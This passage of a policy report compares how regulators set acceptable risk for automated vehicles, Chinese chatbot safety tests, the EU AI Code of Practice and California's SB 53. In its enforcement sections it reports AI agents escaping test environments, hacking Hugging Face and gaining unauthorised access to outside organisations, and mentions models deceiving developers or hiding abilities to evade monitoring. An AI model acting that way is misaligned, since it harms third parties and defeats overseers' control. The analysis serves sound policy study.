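A manufacturer therefore has to argue from other evidence that its vehicle will be safe enough. It does so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The approval authority assesses this argument through spot checks and tests. If satisfied, the authority treats the residual risk as acceptable for market entry, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

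The JRC's voluntary guidance describes three ways to estimate the residual risk. One is to simulate many versions of each traffic situation and weight the results by how often that situation occurs. For example, if a dangerous kind of junction comes up once per 1,000 hours, and one in 100,000 simulated crossings ends in a death, it contributes 10^-8 deaths per hour, a tenth of the EU's indicative limit. If such junctions are actually ten times as common, they reach the limit on their own. The JRC warns that the results are valid only if the manufacturer has described the situations and the system's weaknesses accurately and fully enough.

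The manufacturer can also run its current software against complete recordings of earlier trips and estimate which collisions the vehicle would have had. This allows a comparison with human drivers, although the people in a recording can't react to a vehicle that behaves differently from the original one. The JRC notes that human crash data are hard to match to the exact conditions in which an automated vehicle will operate, and that data on the most severe crashes are scarce.

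A third approach is to break a rare accident down into more common failures. For example, a vehicle might hit an obstacle only if its camera and its laser sensor both miss it. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 100 million. The manufacturer could show that one sensor meets its target with about 30,000 encounters and no misses, while testing the combined rate directly would take about 300 million encounters. But the failures might not be independent, since fog could blind both sensors. If the laser sensor fails in one of every 100 cases where the camera does, the combined rate is one in a million, a hundred times the calculated rate.

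Measuring injuries is another way to get evidence sooner. Suppose a manufacturer set a limit of 10^-5 injuries per hour. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles could show that it met this limit in about five weeks if nobody was hurt. The manufacturer would then have to show that a low injury rate means a low death rate, which may not be true if the vehicle handles minor hazards well but occasionally fails at high speed.

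Once the vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must report serious crashes to the approval authorities without delay, report within a month any safety problems that need fixing, and submit yearly evidence that the system performs as well as the original assessment found. If the simulations were too optimistic, these reports may reveal it, though possibly only after people have been hurt.

### Careful drivers, average drivers and the UN regulation

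Britain chose a human benchmark instead of a number. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reckless.

If such drivers caused half of all road deaths but accounted for very little driving time, a careful driver's death rate would be about half the average. A limit of 10^-7 based on average driving would then become 5 × 10^-8, and demonstrating it would take 60 million hours without a death instead of 30 million. The British standard is easy to explain to the public, but a manufacturer has to work out how often careful drivers kill people, and accident statistics don't record that directly.

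In the EU, manufacturers must also take account of data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" where available. The JRC acknowledges that the 10^-7 figure doesn't reflect such data. A manufacturer that relies on the footnote alone may therefore be using a looser benchmark than the regulation intends. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers may take into account people's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

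WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted an international regulation on automated driving at its session of 22–26 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Countries normally have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation, so this one probably won't take effect before early 2027.

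The UN has put less emphasis on fixed pass marks. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the UN's draft regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. This leaves approval authorities a lot to interpret, so GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, has written a *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which sets explanations and examples beside the legal text.

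### China's pass marks for generative AI

China regulates public chatbots under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, but it doesn't specify a pass mark. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, supplied the detail in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

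A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as false information, promotion of terrorism and incitement to subvert state power. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern the rights of others, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate content and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical advice.

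A provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not use that source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. The remaining checks have these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
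| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model outputs, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The model should answer questions about subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, without producing prohibited content.

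The output test applies to what the model produces before any further processing. The provider must also screen users' inputs and may filter outputs, so users of a model that scores 90% should see prohibited answers less often than one time in ten.

### Legal force and preparation for filing

The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Most of the sample sizes and pass marks are in an appendix provided "for reference", but the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for outputs are in the main text. A provider could in principle use a different method to show that its service is safe.

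In practice, the standard is more binding than its label suggests, because a provider that wants to launch a public chatbot has strong reasons to follow it. The Interim Measures are binding, and the standard is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation by the authorities. A company that used its own test would have to persuade officials that the test was just as good, and would risk delaying its launch.

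It's less clear how strictly officials enforce all the measures. In a note to their translation, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the stricter ones, given fierce competition and rapid model development in China.

Well before it files, a provider removes prohibited material from its training data using keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) and human checks. It then trains the model further on examples of safe answers. For the assessment, it builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly. It also writes three sets of questions, which it updates monthly: at least 2,000 for the output test, at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. If the model falls short, the provider can adjust it and test again. The provider must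 also have a process for repeating its internal assessment after an important update.

Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and government bodies. The companies know what is technically feasible, but they also had an interest in pass marks that their own models could meet.

### What the Chinese figures measure

Testing a chatbot for prohibited content takes far less evidence than testing a vehicle for deaths, because the failures are much more common. With 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% has about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% threshold, while a model at 92% would almost certainly pass. A provider can run this test in days, but a manufacturer would need years to demonstrate a death rate of 10^-7.

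But the pass marks are averages, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one area. The output questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. If a bank of 2,000 had 50 questions on promoting terrorism, a model that failed all 50 and passed everything else would score about 97.5%, which is above the pass mark. The refusal test has the same problem. If a bank of 500 had 20 questions on promoting terrorism, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would refuse 96% and still pass.

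Each failure also counts the same regardless of how much harm it could cause, so an insult about someone's home region lowers the score as much as advice that could kill a patient.

The standard is therefore a poor guide to catastrophic risk. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. An assessor might count weapon instructions as "endangering national security" or as other content prohibited by law, but the test would be unlikely to detect a rare failure. If a model gave usable instructions in one of every 10,000 attempts, a million attempts by users would produce about 100 such answers, but a test of 1,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Even if the assessor found one, it would count as only one of the 100 failures that the standard allows.

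Chinese researchers have addressed these dangers separately, in a 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy. Ziosi and colleagues include it among the independent proposals for managing frontier AI risk. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable outcomes. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

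This framework is voluntary, and a provider can file a chatbot without applying it. A Chinese developer can therefore face detailed numerical requirements for political content and discrimination but still decide for itself how much risk of a catastrophe to accept, much like a US developer with no applicable requirement.

### What a number achieves and what it costs

A number's main advantage is that it gives the developer a clear duty. A Chinese start-up knows that it needs at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, and an official can reject a model that gives only 850 without arguing about what "safe" means. The EU's figure is less decisive because a manufacturer can choose another measure, but it still gives both sides a starting point. A manufacturer that proposed one death per million hours would have to explain why its vehicles should be ten times as dangerous as the Commission's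 example.

Numbers can also make companies comparable, but only if the companies take the same test. Chinese providers write their own question banks, so a model tested on easy questions may score 95% while a safer model scores 91% on harder ones. A common set of secret questions, held by the regulator or an independent evaluator, would make the scores easier to compare. EU manufacturers can choose different metrics. If one reports deaths per hour and another reports collisions per kilometre, the public cannot tell which vehicle is safer.

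A fixed test also encourages developers to optimize for that test. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If those questions overlap with the ones in the final assessment, the score will rise even if the model doesn't handle unfamiliar questions any better. Carmakers have the same incentive to tune their vehicles to known scenarios. The Commission reduces this problem by requiring manufacturers to generate scenarios beyond its own list, and approval authorities can run additional tests.

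False precision is a greater concern for severe, rare harms. For example, a manufacturer's simulations might predict 5 × 10^-8 deaths per hour, half the EU's indicative limit. Its engineers might also think there is a 5% chance that the simulations miss a hazard that would add 2 × 10^-6 deaths per hour. That possibility adds 10^-7 to the expected rate, twice what the simulations predict, and brings the total to 1.5 × 10^-7, above the limit.

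An estimate should include that doubt, but a company trying to meet a limit has a reason to leave it out. The EU requires manufacturers to describe the uncertainty of their results, which lets an approval authority challenge an estimate that looks too exact. Checking how a company arrived at its number is at least as important as checking that the number is below the limit.

The problem would be worse for a general-purpose model, which lacks a vehicle's accident statistics and defined area of operation. Researchers have still proposed numerical limits for frontier models, but a government that adopted one would rely mostly on expert judgement to decide whether a developer had met it.

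## The EU Code of Practice: developers set the criteria and the regulator reviews them

The EU sets no numerical limit on the risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Under a voluntary Code of Practice, each developer defines how much risk is acceptable and justifies that choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models on 2 August 2026. That autumn, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments.

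### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the EU identifies mainly by training compute. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The developer must assess and mitigate such risks from the model's development, release or use. But Article 55 doesn't specify how far the developer must reduce them.

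The Commission appointed independent experts to draft a more detailed code and published it in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter, available from the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with systemic risk. In Commitment 4, the developer promises to set acceptance criteria, apply them to each model and go ahead only if the model meets them.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

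### What signing secures

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't exempt a developer from the law or mean that its models are approved. Only compliance with a European harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a developer has met its Article 55 duties.

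A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but can meet them by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. For example, it could set a limit on the probability of a disaster instead of using the Code's capability tiers, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that this works. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information.

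The Code has become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects a developer either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

### Defining acceptable risk under Measure 4.1

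A signatory must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or critical infrastructure.

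For each of the four risks, the company defines "systemic risk tiers". These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company might set its first cyber tier at a model that helps a skilled hacker work faster, and its second at a model that can attack a well-defended network on its own. For other risks, the company can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

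These tiers are capability thresholds. Signatories can add risk estimates to them but don't have to. A separate measure requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", however, so a signatory can complete the process without giving a numerical probability.

Measure 4.1 also requires the company to explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to justify why this ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Suppose a company accepted a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster from each of the four risks. If the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 250. A company that has only a separate capability tier for each risk can't calculate this total, and it's hard to see how it could show that the total is acceptable.

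The company must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, later improvements in the model and users getting around safeguards. For example, its cyber tier might begin when a model solves 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. If outside testers usually get scores ten percentage points higher than the company's own staff, the company should treat a score of 40% as reaching the tier. If it also expects better tools to add five points after release, it should use 35%. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

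### What happens when the risk is unacceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may also have to withhold the model, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall it.

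Suppose a company finds that its model can attack well-defended networks. It might give access only to vetted security firms, add monitoring and test whether hackers can get around the restrictions. If the remaining risk were too high by the company's own criteria, it would have to keep the model off the market.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments made a similar promise, but they don't have to defend their decisions to a regulator. A signatory to the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company that relied on strict access controls might list the theft of the model. The company must update its report if one of these conditions occurs or if there is a serious incident or near miss.

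The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. The company provides it by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full version can come up to 15 business days later, but the company must still send an interim report containing the justification without delay. So the regulator reviews a decision the company has already made, possibly when customers are already using the model.

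### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk that has tiers, signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies, but must explain their assumptions and how uncertain they are.

The forecast matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company thinks there is a 70% chance that it will have a model at the next cyber tier within a year. If the safeguards for that tier would take a year to build, the model will probably be ready first. The company should start work on the safeguards now and plan for a possible delay to the model.

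A company that predicts an early date may also have to act sooner, because Measure 4.2 covers risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. Companies therefore have a reason to predict late dates. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, including the forecasts, so it can compare each company's predictions with what happened. If a company's models reached several tiers a year earlier than it had predicted, the AI Office could reasonably demand a wider safety margin.

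### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code has lighter requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model." A company can use an earlier model as the reference if that model has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has received its report, or if that model was released before the Code's publication. In both cases the company must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

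The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company must not be able to foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, its scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Third, there must be no known differences between the two models, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

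If a model passes these tests for cyber offence, the company doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. This helps a company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but gives little relief to one releasing its most capable model yet.

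The rule makes a past decision the baseline for new ones. If a company accepted too much risk from the reference model, it could accept the same risk again with less scrutiny. Small increases could also accumulate, because a company doesn't have to compare every new model with the same reference. If ten successive models each scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would be ten points above the original. The AI Office could object that the total increase was material, but it would have to notice the pattern. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or apply the full requirements.

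### Cyber offence in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI, which has signed the Code, sets two cyber tiers in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

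| What the Code requires | OpenAI's published text on cyber offence |
|---|---|
| Tiers based on capability | High and Critical |
| Measurable tiers | Describes the abilities in words, without a test score |
| At least one tier the model hasn't reached | Critical, as long as no model has reached it |
| Safeguards for each tier | Describes them in outline |
| Safety margin | Gives no size |
| Forecast of the next tier | Gives no dates |
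| Justification that the risk is acceptable | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Before OpenAI releases a model at the High tier, an internal group reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release it. The Code requires much the same sequence of testing, adding safeguards and making a decision. But if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have no cyber tier left that its models hadn't reached, and would need to define a new one.

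The main gap, in the last row, is that OpenAI defines how bad a severe harm is but not what likelihood of one is acceptable after safeguards. "Sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how low the risk must be, which a company is supposed to define under the Code.

A fuller justification could start by limiting the yearly chance of a cyberattack that severe to 1 in 10,000. If the unprotected model created a 1-in-500 chance, safeguards that stopped 19 of every 20 attempts would reduce it to exactly 1 in 10,000, leaving no safety margin. To halve the remaining risk, the safeguards would have to stop 39 of every 40 attempts. The AI Office could then ask for evidence that they do.

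OpenAI's text also has a gap on harmful manipulation, for which the Code requires tiers. In the same version, the company stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would handle it through its other policies.

None of this proves that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because the company may have given the AI Office unpublished forecasts and margins. Signatories must give the AI Office their complete framework, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public therefore can't tell how much risk OpenAI considers acceptable, or whether the AI Office has accepted the company's reasons.

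### How a regulator can judge without its own limit

Suppose one signatory accepts a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that its model will enable a cyberattack costing €10 billion, and another accepts only 1 in 100,000. Both have measurable tiers, good tests and a safety margin. The AI Office can check whether each estimate is accurate, but the Code includes no standard for judging whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is acceptable, even though it is 100 times the other company's limit.

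In the statement released with the Code, the experts who chaired the drafting mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but don't explain why the Code sets no acceptable level of risk. The Code's recitals suggest some reasons: the best safety methods for these models are still developing, and the duties should be proportionate to the risk. A fixed figure could become outdated, and companies couldn't reliably show that they had met it. The AI Act doesn't contain a figure either, and a group of appointed experts would have had a weak mandate to decide how many deaths Europeans should tolerate.

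Critics reply that companies are effectively assessing themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Several researchers and two members of the European Parliament also signed. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much compute companies use and how their models score in tests. Verification would show whether a company had met its own limit, but not whether that limit was too high.

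The AI Office has some ways to challenge a lax limit. It can compare companies' justifications and ask one why it accepts far more risk than the others, though this won't reveal a problem if every company accepts too much risk. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a company can't easily defend a method that its competitors have improved on. The AI Office can also reject a justification if the company ignores the overall risk or claims more certainty than the tests support.

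The AI Office could go further by publishing guidance on what it will normally accept. The Code already says that signatories should read it together with such guidance. For example, the Office could say that it expects a particularly strong justification from any company that accepts a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Companies could still argue for a different level, much as carmakers can depart from the Commission's indicative figure for driverless vehicles. This seems better than leaving officials to develop their own limits privately, since companies would know what to expect and the public could object.

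All of these methods require enough skilled staff. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the EU's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and much higher pay for technical experts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can require developers to hand over documents and other information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

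It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

The questions about safety came after two sets of incidents that summer, reported in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme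 cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a serious problem for a system based on companies' own risk assessments, because a company that doesn't know how often its agents escape can't show that the risk of escape is acceptable.

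The AI Office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

It's unclear how far the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the escapes outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the AI Office won't apply the rules during testing, but the law applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development.

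OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a broader duty when they signed the Code, which covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. Under Measure 4.2, they promised to proceed with development only if the risk was acceptable. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission can fine them only for breaching the AI Act. If the lawyers are right, a company could break this promise during testing without penalty under the Act.

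The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, and had imposed no penalty by early December. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

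## California's frontier AI law: developers are held to the thresholds they publish

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The Legislature set no acceptable level of risk, so the Attorney General can enforce the commitments each company publishes. No California official has the job of asking a developer why it considers a risk acceptable, as an EU official can. New York and Illinois have since passed laws based on much the same text.

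### Who has to comply

A developer comes under SB 53 when it starts training a model that will take more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to publish a framework.

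A start-up with $50 million in sales could therefore release a model as capable as any rival's without setting any thresholds. Legislators found in the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

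- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some harms that developers treat as severe. If criminals closely directed a model through a $5 billion cyberattack, the attack would seem to fall outside the second category because people were supervising the model. Forty unconnected attacks costing $100 million each would also fall outside the definition, since no single incident would exceed $1 billion. A drop in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

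The Legislature also excluded information that people can already get in substantially similar form from another source. The test is therefore one of marginal risk, but its baseline is unusual because it leaves out foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data). A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same pathogen instructions, but not to a competitor's chatbot. Without that restriction, once one company released a model that provided such information, other developers could claim the exclusion for their own models.

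SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define which harms a framework must address, but it sets no limit on how likely those harms may be. A company could publish a framework that tolerated a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and SB 53 would not stop it from releasing a model on those terms. The company could still face a negligence claim, since SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place.

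### Publishing thresholds and following them

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is how the company defines and assesses the capability thresholds it uses to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A company can set several tiers of thresholds. The framework must also describe how the company chooses safeguards based on the assessment results, reviews them before a release, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft.

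The framework must cover extensive internal use as well as release. A developer must manage the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight, so SB 53 avoids part of the EU's uncertainty about escapes during testing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

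The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. Neither the framework nor the model's release needs state approval.

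### Incident reports

A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
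- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

These conditions are narrow. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt or the thieves caused a catastrophe. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, only the last category could plausibly have applied, and only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way that category describes.

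### What a breach costs

Only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the same committee analysis.

The total could be higher, because SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a company releases a model without three of the safeguards its framework requires, that might count as one violation or three.

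Detecting a breach is difficult too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those employees are probably the state's best source, since the state otherwise sees a company's test results only in summaries the company writes.

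### The incentive to be vague

Suppose two companies have models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The first has promised to release such a model only if outside testers get past its safeguards in no more than 10 of 1,000 attempts. The second has promised "appropriate safeguards". Testers get past each company's safeguards in 15 of 1,000 attempts, and both companies release their models, exposing the public to the same risk. The first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate.

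Strict thresholds create the same problem as precise ones. A company that limits a yearly risk to 1 in a million would break its framework, and could be fined, if it released a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000, while a company that tolerates 1 in 1,000 could release the same model lawfully.

A developer can also weaken its framework before a difficult release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and justify a change, and doesn't require the justification to be good. Read literally, the deadline seems to let a company adopt a lower standard, release a model under it the next day and publish the change four weeks later. That would look bad, and the transparency report published with the model would have to summarise an assessment made under the framework.

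Other pressures favor precise thresholds. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised measurable tiers, and a clear limit that a company kept is useful evidence in a negligence case. The fines are also small enough that a large developer could risk publishing precise thresholds. But the greater deterrent to precision is probably the bad publicity if the Attorney General found that a company had broken its own safety promises. A company can avoid that publicity by promising less, so it would have an incentive to be vague even without fines.

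### Separate compliance frameworks

Some of this caution shows in how companies organise their documents. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, where it could go beyond the law or depart from it.

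The main difference is that the state can fine Anthropic for failing to follow the compliance framework, which the company wrote to meet SB 53. Anthropic can make more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, or drop them, with less legal risk. This helps if the company would otherwise make no ambitious promises. But outsiders now have to read two documents to learn what a company intends to do, and they may mistake a voluntary promise for an enforceable one.

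Suppose a company promises in its voluntary policy to withhold a model that reaches a certain level, but promises only an additional review in its compliance framework. If it carries out the review and releases the model, it has followed the compliance framework but may still have a problem under SB 53. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy counts too. And if the company publicly claims to be following its voluntary policy when it isn't, that could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

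### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as its first model at the "High" cyber tier of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High.

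Under the framework, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a High model (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its safeguards against misuse included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and using automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI was missing another set of safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as protections in case the model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group argued that the High classification required these safeguards, and that OpenAI had therefore violated its own framework and SB 53.

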